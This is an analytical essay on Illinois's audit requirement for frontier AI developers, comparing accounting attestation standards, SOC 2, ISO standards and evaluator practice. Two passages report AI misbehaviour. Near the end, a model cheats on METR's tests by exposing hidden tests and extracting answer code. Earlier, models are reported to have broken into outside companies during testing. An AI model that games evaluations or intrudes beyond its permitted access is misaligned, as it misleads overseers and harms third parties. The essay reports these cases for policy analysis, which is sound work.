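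### NYU Stern's replies to the objectors

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the objection that audits are premature "weak" because developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. The Center also expects the law to act as a "catalyst" for expertise and standards. Pritzker signed the law almost 18 months before the audit duty begins, which is probably long enough to prepare a workable method for a handful of companies. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee that people will agree on what it means. Khan gives the example of a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

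The Center also replies that the audit is limited in scope, because auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework and do not evaluate the model or whether its safeguards are adequate. Experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, but an auditor can establish whether a promised test took place without resolving that disagreement. If the framework is precise, this answers much of TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations".

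Requiring developers to buy compliance checks will make audit firms better at those checks, but it will give them much less reason to work out how to judge whether a framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit in NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He wants outside evaluation of the risks themselves to come next.

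### Why the sponsors and two developers backed the bill

The bill's sponsors spoke mostly about urgency. Mary Edly-Allen, its Senate sponsor, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. She also said that Illinois would not wait for Congress, and CBS News reported her view that legislators should not repeat their hands-off approach to social media. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that she said the audits were meant to ensure compliance. At the signing, Daniel Didech compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, for which he said the government had built safeguards.

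These are reasons to act soon, but they don't settle whether compulsory audits create standards. Didech was comfortable keeping the audit clause because he thought capable firms already existed. That is in some tension with the argument about demand, which depends on the premise that a mandate must create many of those firms.

OpenAI supports the mandate but wants the federal government to do the technical work. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, names independent audits as one of three core elements that state laws should share. He adds that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could handle better. The OpenAI proposal that Khan examines calls for annual audits under common standards that work across jurisdictions. It would also have the federal Center for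 AI Standards and Innovation certify outside assessors and write standards for their technical assessments. Khan points out that common standards would save developers from duplicate audits but would also help the industry shape the rules.

### Anthropic's proposal to start within six months

Anthropic has gone further than Illinois on timing. In a June 2026 policy framework, it proposed requiring large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment (Anthropic, 2026). The company accepted that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist" and wanted governments to build one by publishing standards for evaluators, exploring a licensing system and arranging public or pooled funding. Under this plan, evaluators would start work before the standards were in place.

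The proposed task is harder than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the evaluator would have to make its own assessment of the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, after examining the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with its safety framework. Under the proposal, the developer would certify its own compliance each year, with penalties for material misrepresentation.

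But starting early is easier because the evaluator would publish a review explaining whether the developer's reasoning was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate and where the evaluator disagreed. Readers can judge such a review without an agreed standard, as scientists do with referee reports. The Illinois verdict on whether a company "substantially complied" is much harder to interpret without one.

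Before a licensing system existed, someone would still have to decide which evaluators were "qualified". Anthropic suggests several ways for a government agency to do this, the simplest being case-by-case review. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. To counter this, it suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. These safeguards address some of the critics' concerns about a mandate without standards, but Illinois adopted none of them. The proposal therefore supports an early mandate overseen by an agency more than it supports the Illinois clause as enacted.

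### Underwriters Laboratories and grain grading

Supporters also appeal to history. Malackowski and Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in their column that needs have arisen before and that measurement and a profession then followed, twice in Chicago. Neither example, as they tell it, involves a legal mandate.

The Malackowskis' first example is Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety tester. They write that an insurance investigator opened it in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers were insisting that their products were safe. The demand for testing seems to have come from insurers, who would presumably have paid for many of the fires. The Malackowskis do not explain who wrote the first test standards, or whether or when testing became compulsory. On their account, the case supports starting to test before a profession exists, but it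 isn't evidence for or against a mandate.

The Malackowskis place the grain example decades earlier, when buyers in Chicago had to inspect each wagonload and trust the seller about whatever they could not see. The Chicago Board of Trade defined grades and had grain inspected against them, so that a receipt meant the same thing to everyone. Traders wanted a reliable measure, their own exchange wrote the standard, and inspection followed. If that order is right, the case supports writing the standard first. The Malackowskis mention no law that made grading compulsory, so they leave open whether compulsion played any part.

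They conclude that "the sequence never varies": a technology arrives, someone finds a way to measure it, a profession forms, and the market trusts the measurement only after that. Two brief anecdotes cannot establish a rule that strong. The sequence also doesn't include a legal requirement, though one appears in their third example, the securities laws of the 1930s.

Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and hope that independent verification would let an insurance market form. If so, insurers cannot yet pay for the first audits or insist on them. That is a decent argument for a mandate, because the law would create demand for audits before insurers can.

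### Whether early methods would harden

The main objection to starting early is that the first methods may outlast their usefulness. Once an audit firm has written manuals and trained its staff, it will want to keep using the same methods. Developers will organise their records around what the auditor requested last time, and readers will want to compare each year's report with the previous one. Khan makes a related point about federal benchmarks for AI risk, which she considers "more durable than the statute" because they determine what the law means in practice.

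If the first Illinois audits mostly confirm that documents exist, that could become what people mean by an AI safety audit. Brundage and colleagues have a much more demanding audit in mind, in which auditors get deep access to non-public information and evaluate the developer's systems as well as its claims. A developer used to the less demanding kind would have good reason to resist the change.

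However, standards written before any audits can also become hard to change, and they would be based on less experience. Anthropic's 2024 case for trying out a testing regime first rested on the same concern. Replacing an audit method should also be fairly cheap at first, when the change affects only a few developers and auditors. Replacing it will cost more if other states copy the Illinois clause and more firms invest in the same approach.

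The objection is therefore a better reason for treating early methods as provisional than for postponing audits. But someone has to be responsible for revising those methods. SB 813 would require California's commission to review its standards at least once a year, while Illinois has not made anyone responsible for revisions. If Illinois still hasn't done so after several rounds of audits, the critics' objection will look much stronger.

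### How to tell standards from paperwork

Some evidence of whether the mandate is working should be available before the first reports. If it is working as supporters hope, audit firms and evaluators will run trial audits during 2027, publish their methods and respond to criticism. If firms only advertise their services, the law will have created a market for audits but done little to develop standards.

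Another sign will be whether the commitments in developers' frameworks become easier to check, which researchers can track because developers have to publish and justify material changes. It would be encouraging if a developer replaced a vague line about seeking expert input with a promise to consult a named type of expert before each release. If commitments become vaguer as the first audit approaches, developers are probably preparing to pass it.

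The reports will be harder to interpret, because a favourable one could mean that the developer behaved well or that the auditor looked at very little. A more direct test would be to have two auditors examine the same records separately and compare their conclusions. If they disagree, their notes should show which questions a standard needs to settle. The Act doesn't require this, but a developer could agree to it.

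Incidents that come to light later would test the audits too. Freedman and Hadfield describe how Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident, and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. An auditor might have found the break-ins by examining a sample of the test logs, but almost certainly not by reading only the testing policy. If similar incidents from periods already audited come to light after 2028, it will be worth checking whether the auditors looked at the relevant logs and whether they changed their methods afterwards.

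## The case that accountants' existing standards are enough

Accountants already have general rules, called attestation standards, for examining many subjects besides accounts, including whether an organisation has complied with a law. They can cite these in reply to critics of the Illinois clause, who say that auditors have no standards to work from, and to the many supporters who accept this but expect standards to appear. An opinion article in Accounting Today, *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, argues that accountants have long audited systems too large to check item by item, and that their methodology is "still ready".

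If that is right, Illinois doesn't need a new body to write auditing standards before 2028. Accounting firms would apply existing rules, which would also weaken the argument that the state has left private firms to invent their own. The attestation standards supply most of the procedure for an audit, but they help much less with vague promises in a developer's framework, and they leave the amount of testing largely to the auditor.

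### What the attestation standards cover

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the attestation standards for US accountants. These standards provide for three kinds of engagement. In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. A review gives only limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the result of each, without giving an opinion.

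Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that one section of the attestation standards applies to every engagement, another set covers different kinds of engagement, and a few sections deal with particular subjects. One of these, AT-C 315, covers compliance with laws, including requirements that aren't financial. *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*, a chapter in a Wiley guide for practitioners, gives the example of electronic payment networks that require their members to complete a compliance examination.

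ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA based the general, examination and review sections of its attestation standards on ISAE 3000, so auditors in different countries should find the approach familiar.

The profession's best argument is that an accountant obtains the same level of assurance in an examination as in an audit of financial statements, as the AICPA-affiliated Center for Audit Quality points out (CAQ 2022). The Illinois Act does not specify a level of assurance, but an accountant who agreed to perform an examination would settle it.

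### From accepting the work to signing the opinion

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, keeps two older AICPA texts that set out the steps in detail. *AT Section 101* covers attestation in general, and *AT Section 601* covers compliance with laws and contracts. The AICPA has since replaced both for its own members, but they remain a good guide to how accountants approach the work.

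Before accepting an engagement, the accountant has to be independent, know enough about the subject, and have reason to believe that suitable criteria exist. The developer has to accept responsibility for its compliance and evaluate that compliance itself. Evidence to support its evaluation must also exist or be obtainable. A developer that kept no record of why it approved a release might not meet this last requirement.

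The developer then normally signs an assertion, a written statement that it complied. The AICPA's newer direct examination does not require one. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) described this kind of engagement as helpful for new and emerging nonfinancial subjects, where a client may lack the expertise to measure its own performance. Although AI safety seems to fit that description, the Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants cannot use a direct examination for subjects that have their own section in the attestation standards, such as compliance with laws. The AICPA found the boundaries of that section unclear enough to publish *Interpretation No. 1 of AT-C Section 315* (2022), on engagements whose criteria come from a law or contract. An audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as Illinois puts it, still looks like a standard case of compliance attestation.

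The assertion would be a real gain because the Illinois Act doesn't otherwise require one. A developer that signed a materially false assertion might also break the Act's ban on misleading statements, so its managers would have reason to investigate before signing. If they refused to sign, the auditor would disclaim an opinion (formally decline to reach one) under the PCAOB text, unless the evidence supported an adverse one. A disclaimer probably wouldn't satisfy the Act, which requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied.

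#### Planning around risk

The accountant next considers how the opinion could turn out to be wrong. The PCAOB text divides this risk into three parts:

- Inherent risk is the chance of a material breach if the company had no relevant controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch such a breach.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would miss it.

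Auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and the chance that their tests will miss a breach to get the overall risk of missing one. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5 per cent overall risk of missing a material breach, and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent. The tests may then have up to a 12.5 per cent chance of missing a breach, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05. If the auditor has no evidence that the controls work and sets both inherent risk and control risk at 100 per cent, the tests may have no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing one.

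An auditor judging inherent risk should consider how complex the requirements are, how long the company has been subject to them, how well it has complied before, and how much harm a breach could do. All four point to high risk for an AI developer in 2028, so an accountant who followed the standards would do a lot of testing in the first audits. But the risk percentages are judgements, and nobody has years of past audits of AI developers to base them on.

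#### Gathering evidence

The accountant gathers evidence by interviewing managers and staff, inspecting documents, observing operations and testing compliance directly. Under the PCAOB text, the choice of tests, and whether they produced enough evidence, are matters of professional judgement. This seriously weakens the claim that existing standards are enough, because the accountant still has to decide how many release decisions to examine and how thoroughly to verify a written test record.

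The article in Accounting Today raises a different difficulty, arguing that developers keep so much secret, including model weights and the origins of training data, that an auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. Illinois removes much of this obstacle by giving auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and an auditor seldom needs the weights to find out whether a test took place. If a developer withheld the test results, though, the auditor would be right to disclaim an opinion, and accountants have an established way of doing so, which evaluators may not.

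Accountants may hire specialists for technical work, but they must know enough to explain the objectives to the specialist and judge whether the work met them. An accounting firm could therefore ask an evaluator to examine a developer's bioweapons test, but it could not simply attach the evaluator's findings to its own report if nobody on the audit team could recognise a poor test.

#### Reaching an opinion

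The accountant gives an opinion on whether the company complied "in all material respects". To decide what is material, the accountant considers the nature of each requirement, the kind and frequency of breaches, and what the report's readers need. These factors help clarify the "material deviations" that an Illinois auditor must describe, but they don't establish whether skipping one safety test out of ten is material.

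Under the PCAOB text, the opinion is also not a legal ruling on compliance, and a breach discovered later does not by itself show that the audit was poor. One reason is that tests that catch honest mistakes may fail when managers collude to hide something.

The Illinois report must contain more than a compliance opinion. Accountants treat an opinion on internal controls as a separate examination that needs its own suitable criteria, and advice on improving compliance as consulting work under different standards. An accounting firm could do all of this for one client, but it would have to work out how to present parts with different levels of assurance in a single report.

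### Whether a safety framework provides suitable criteria

The PCAOB's general text requires criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. Objective criteria are free from bias, measurable ones allow reasonably consistent results, and complete ones leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. The international tradition uses a slightly different list. For example, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *4043 Audit Criteria* includes relevance, completeness, reliability and neutrality.

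Criteria that experts have written and opened to public comment ordinarily pass this test. A safety framework is written by the company under audit, so the accountant may use it only after checking it against each attribute. Similarly, FRAS Canada's *Suitable criteria* explains that auditors cannot presume criteria to be suitable unless they are established criteria or prescribed by law. The Illinois Act lists what a framework must address, and a firm might argue that this list prescribes the criteria. But the developer decides what to promise about each matter, and the auditor has to measure against those promises.

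The measurability test could stop an audit, because accountants should not perform an engagement when the criteria are so subjective or vague that competent people could not ordinarily get reasonably consistent results. NetChoice could have cited this rule to support its complaint about undefined terms. The same rule applies to reviews, so an accountant cannot avoid the problem by offering limited assurance.

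In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant could check that every release had a dated test record and a signed approval, and report the results without judging anything vague. CAQ notes that the parties to a contract that calls for an "audit" may decide that such procedures meet their needs. But Illinois requires a description of whether the developer substantially complied, and agreed-upon procedures produce no opinion on that. In the PCAOB's version, the report's users must also agree to the procedures and take responsibility for whether they are sufficient, which the public and the attorney general would not have done.

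A firm is more likely to accept the framework and disclose how it dealt with the unclear parts. The PCAOB text allows the accountant to add a paragraph explaining how management interprets a requirement. If a developer thinks "adequate safeguards" means whatever its safety committee approved, readers would at least learn that. But this also lets the developer easily keep a vague promise by choosing an interpretation it has already met.

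Suitable criteria can also differ from one company to another. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by whether customers were content with how it resolved their complaints, and another by the number of repeat purchases. Two AI developers could similarly receive favourable opinions for meeting very different safety tests, and a reader could not tell from the opinions alone which developer had the harder test.

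### A promise that two auditors could read differently

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before releasing a model, it will test whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. If the model can, the developer promises to release it only with adequate safeguards. Many frameworks will probably contain similar promises, because the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to address thresholds, mitigations, and how they review whether the mitigations are adequate.

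The promise to run a test is fairly easy to audit. The auditor can get the test logs, compare their dates with the release date, confirm that the developer tested the model it released, and check whether the score crossed the threshold. Two competent auditors should usually agree, though they could differ if the developer tested an early version and then trained the model further, since the promise doesn't specify which version to test.

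The promise about safeguards is much harder to audit. Suppose the model crossed the threshold and the developer added a filter to block requests for help with attacks. In the developer's own trial, the filter stopped 970 of 1,000 harmful requests. An outside tester found a way round the filter after two working days. The developer's safety committee discussed both results, decided that few attackers would persist that long, recorded its reasons and approved the release.

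One auditor thinks the promise let the developer judge what was adequate, so she checks that the committee saw the evidence, followed its procedure and gave reasons. She concludes that the developer complied.

Another auditor thinks the promise was about the safeguards themselves. He hires a specialist, who also bypasses the filter. He reports a material deviation, because the filter needs to stop persistent attackers.

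Both auditors may have followed the attestation standards. Each gathered relevant evidence and exercised judgement, but they disagree about what the developer promised. A more cautious colleague might refuse to give any opinion on the safeguards, citing the rule against vague criteria.

The developer could prevent most of this disagreement by writing a more precise promise. It might commit to a filter that blocks at least 95 per cent of a published set of requests and that an outside team cannot get round in 40 hours. Both auditors would then probably find that this release met the first condition and failed the second. But the developer would still choose the thresholds, and the audit would be just as reliable if it chose 80 per cent and four hours instead.

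### Why sampling helps less than usual

Accountants often test a sample because a company has too many transactions to check them all. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 5 per cent of a company's payments lacked proper approval. If the true figure were 5 per cent, each payment chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of being properly approved. The chance that every payment in a sample of *n* was properly approved would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which is about 5.1 per cent for 58 payments and 4.8 per cent for 59. An auditor who finds no failures among 59 payments can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent.

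The sample has to grow quickly if the auditor wants to rule out lower failure rates:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence | Items needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

An AI developer might release five major models in a year. The auditor can examine all five and report whether the developer followed its rules on those releases. The small number matters when the auditor assesses internal controls, as Illinois requires, and readers want to know whether the release process is reliable. A process that failed 5 per cent of the time would still produce five clean releases in a row about 77 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, five clean releases rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent.

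Even these figures are generous, because they assume that each release is independent. The same staff and software may test every model, so one flaw could affect them all. The tolerable failure rate is also lower for AI developers. A company can survive a few payments made without proper approval, but few people would accept a developer wrongly releasing one in twenty dangerous models.

Sampling is more useful for things that developers do often, such as granting access to model weights or running individual safety tests. An auditor could use software to check thousands of access records. An article in Accounting Today correctly notes that bank auditors examine the controls over transactions instead of every transaction, and the comparison works well for records like these. It works badly for a release committee that meets a few times a year, since there are too few decisions to show a pattern.

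### Whether the phrase in the Act can mean these standards

The Illinois Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which is also the name, often shortened to GAAS, of the rules for auditing financial statements. The PCAOB's compliance text distinguishes those rules from the attestation standards, contrasting materiality in a compliance examination with materiality in a financial statement audit "in accordance with GAAS". In the profession's strict usage, attestation standards are not GAAS.

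But the strict reading would leave part of the Act with no effect, because the rules for auditing financial statements cannot govern an audit of a safety framework. Courts generally try to avoid such readings. The Act uses the phrase in lower case, does not define it and does not mention the AICPA, so a judge has some room to read it more broadly, and the attestation standards would be an obvious candidate for inclusion. Accountants also use the name more loosely. For example, *Wiley Practitioner's Guide to GAAS 2022* contains an attestation standard, *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*.

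Under the PCAOB's general text, an accountant who expresses assurance must follow AICPA professional standards that provide for that assurance. A certified public accountant who signed an Illinois audit report would therefore probably have to follow the attestation standards, however a court interpreted the Act's phrase.

It is harder to argue that the phrase means only these standards. The Act allows any competent and independent third party to do the audit, even one without an accounting licence. If the attestation standards were compulsory, an evaluator would have to follow rules that accountants wrote for accountants. State law could complicate matters further. The AICPA noted in *Statements on Standards for Attestation Engagements* (2016) that state accountancy laws use the word "attest" in different senses than it does.

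The Illinois clause is probably best read to mean that an attestation examination is one way to satisfy it. An evaluator could then use another method, but would have to persuade the attorney general, and perhaps a judge, that it was also "generally accepted". Accounting firms have an advantage because they can point to published standards that already carry professional authority.

### SOC 2

Accountants have also written criteria for technology companies. The best known are the criteria for SOC 2, a report on the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. A cloud storage company might give one to a business customer that wants to know whether its files will be secure. The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee wrote the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security,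 and the company chooses which of the others to include.

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period and describes the tests and their results.

SOC 2 supports the profession's case because it shows that accountants can develop a usable system for a nonfinancial subject. Companies use a common set of criteria, and customers who receive a Type 2 report can see what the accountant tested. The Type 2 format would also suit Illinois, because it separates having a policy from following it. An auditor could list each test of a developer's release process and its result.

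However, the SOC 2 criteria mostly describe goals, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. Two companies with favourable reports can therefore have quite different levels of security, and a customer who asks only whether a supplier has a report won't notice the difference. The profession is also concerned about quality. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has issued guidance on SOC 2 risks for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The guidance doesn't show how common poor reports are, but it suggests that following an established format is not enough to ensure good work.

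SOC 2 also had an easier subject, because its criteria could build on established practice. Security specialists broadly agree that a company should restrict access to its systems and remove former employees' accounts. There is much less agreement about how well a safeguard must resist attack before a developer can release a dangerous model.

The AICPA could still write criteria for AI safety. One of its committees has already written criteria for judging whether a set of data matches its description, in *Criteria for describing a set of data and evaluating its integrity* (2024). Under the PCAOB's general text, criteria are automatically suitable if they come from a body that the AICPA's governing council has designated. If such a body wrote criteria for safety frameworks, their suitability would be settled. But the profession would then have written both the audit method and the criteria,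 which is much closer to what critics of the Illinois clause fear than anything accountants have done so far.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

International standards offer a different model, in which a certification body checks how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI and its risks. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify those systems. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it to make certification more consistent, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*. Mark Thirlwell of BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose assessments could differ radically.

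ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses the lack of auditor qualification rules. A customer or regulator can ask whether a certification body meets it, while the Illinois Act has no comparable standard for auditors. But ISO/IEC 42006 covers certification of management systems, and a body that is good at this may know little about testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and decide how to deal with them, but it leaves out the hardest part of the criteria, which is the level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. A developer could manage its procedures well and still choose weak thresholds. Certification might give an Illinois auditor useful evidence about internal controls, but it would not establish whether the developer kept its promises about a particular release.

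A developer can make these standards matter more by committing to them in its framework. The Act already requires the developer to describe how it incorporates international standards. If the developer promised in its framework to obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor could easily check whether it had, but the check would reveal little about catastrophic risk.

### What the firms and the AICPA have offered

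The Big Four accounting firms have been developing AI assurance services, mostly for companies that use AI. In June 2025, Accountancy Vanmorgen, a Dutch trade publication, summarised a Financial Times report on their plans. PwC's UK firm expected to launch an AI assurance service soon and was already testing clients' chatbots and other applications for accuracy and bias. Richard Tedder, a partner at Deloitte, expected demand from companies that rely on AI for critical functions and from consumers who use it for health or finances. The firms hoped the work could bring in revenue comparable to that from their earlier sustainability services.

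Pragasen Morgan, who is responsible for technology risk at EY in the UK, was more doubtful. He thought firms were still far from being able to give unambiguous assurance on an AI model, because AI systems keep developing and can be unpredictable. Nicola Morini Bianzino, EY's global chief technology officer, had expressed similar doubts in 2024, in Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*. He thought AI audits might look more like risk management at a financial institution than a certifying mark, and said of such a mark, "I don't know technically how we would do that." KPMG was then developing attestation on whether data sets were accurate and followed certain standards, a far narrower task.

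These doubts are about vouching for a model. An Illinois auditor mainly has to check what the developer did, so EY's caution doesn't mean that accounting firms can't do the work. But a firm that doubts whether anyone can certify a model has a strong reason to read "adequate safeguards" as the first auditor in the example did, by checking that the right committee approved them. Accounting firms may therefore choose this less demanding interpretation even if they apply the attestation standards carefully.

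The AICPA's plans also count against the claim that the general standards are enough. In February 2026, its Auditing Standards Board proposed revising the general, examination and review sections and adding two new sections on sustainability information. The Journal of Accountancy lists subject sections on matters such as financial forecasts, compliance and service companies' controls, but none specifically on AI. If the board adopts the changes, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. The first Illinois audits will probably start before then, although firms may adopt the new sections early.

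According to the article, two of whose authors work on audit and attestation standards at the AICPA, accountants often borrow from the standards for other kinds of work when the attestation standards don't cover a problem. The article says this may lead to "inappropriate diversity in practice". Firms have had plenty of practice with sustainability. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73 per cent obtained outside assurance on at least part of it. The AICPA still decided that accountants needed more specific rules for that work, and accountants have much less experience of auditing AI safety.

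## The case for standards that grow out of technical evaluators' practice

Accountants have an established way to check whether a company kept a promise, but they would have to hire specialists to judge whether a frontier model was tested well. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce run such tests professionally. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to develop auditing standards by carrying out audits, publishing their methods and turning the ones that worked into rules.

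By the end of 2026, evaluators had made progress on the terms of an audit, such as what an outsider may see, how long the work takes and who can redact the report. They had made much less progress on interpreting the results of model tests, and they had very little experience with the signed compliance opinion that Illinois requires.

### A wider idea of an audit

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed version of this view. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who may not all agree with every claim. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and rigorous third-party evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

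An Illinois auditor compares a developer with its own framework and with Section 10 of the Act. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor compare it with industry best practice, so a developer could not do well simply by promising little. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI system permanently deleting critical files.
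- Failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights.
- "Emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The authors checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. The Illinois Act covers much less because it addresses only catastrophic risks.

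Covering the four risks is the first of eight design principles. The others are to audit the company as a whole, state the level of assurance, get deep but secure access, keep conclusions up to date, use independent experts, follow a rigorous but adaptable process, and report the results clearly.

The principle of auditing the whole company is meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the risk. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The developer could also loosen a filter after the audit, combine two safe components into an unsafe system, or protect its public product well but its model weights badly. Under this principle, auditors would therefore examine models, computing hardware and governance together.

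The proposal would also change the Illinois model by keeping conclusions up to date. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the AI model's version and safety settings, and would lapse when those change. An annual report has no such mechanism, so its readers could rely on a finding about a system that the developer has since altered.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the dates are what they thought possible in January 2026.

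| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, company statements, some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
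| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Their dates for reaching both levels assume large investments. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

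AAL-1 would not be enough for Illinois. At that level the auditor largely accepts what the company says and cannot detect gaps between its documents and its practice, which are the main thing a compliance audit should find. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model under audit is the one in use. The paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", is very close to what an Illinois auditor has to establish. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company the Act covers 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

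The levels would help with one of the Act's omissions, because readers of a report that stated its level would know how hard the auditor had looked. But the levels do not define "adequate safeguards". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. They suggest tracking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show where the criteria are failing.

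### Compliance reviews and AEF-1

Aidan Homewood, one of Brundage's co-authors, had earlier co-written a paper on a task much closer to the Illinois audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a review in which an independent party assesses whether a company complies with its own framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews, so the idea did not begin with legislators.

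The paper discusses who should do the review and when, what information reviewers should use, how they should assess compliance, what to disclose, and how a finding of noncompliance should affect development and deployment. Illinois has settled some of these questions by requiring an annual audit and a redacted public report, but it has not settled how to assess compliance or whether a bad result should delay the next release.

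The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has written a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose who did the work, its scope, the limits on their access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment must not depend on the result, and they should be free to choose their own methods.

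Several organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily, and one disclosure shows the standard's value and limits. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five days for its Astra model. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Without the disclosure, readers might have assumed that SecureBio had enough time. But the standard gave SecureBio no power to insist on more, and disclosing the shortage did not make the evaluation thorough.

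A mandate could strengthen the evaluators' position. The Illinois audit is annual and doesn't have to fit into the days before a launch, and the auditor has a legal right to see the necessary materials. An evaluator with that right could use AEF-1 to negotiate instead of to record what it failed to get.

NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has also produced a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry association, says outside assessment can confirm or supplement a company's internal work "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues would have auditors define their own tests and measures rather than only validate the company's. If evaluators do not write the rules, the developers' narrower version is the most obvious substitute.

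### One model and three time horizons

A standard for interpreting model tests would need tests that give reasonably stable results. METR (2026) had trouble getting such results in June, when it tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about ten hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

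METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
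|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
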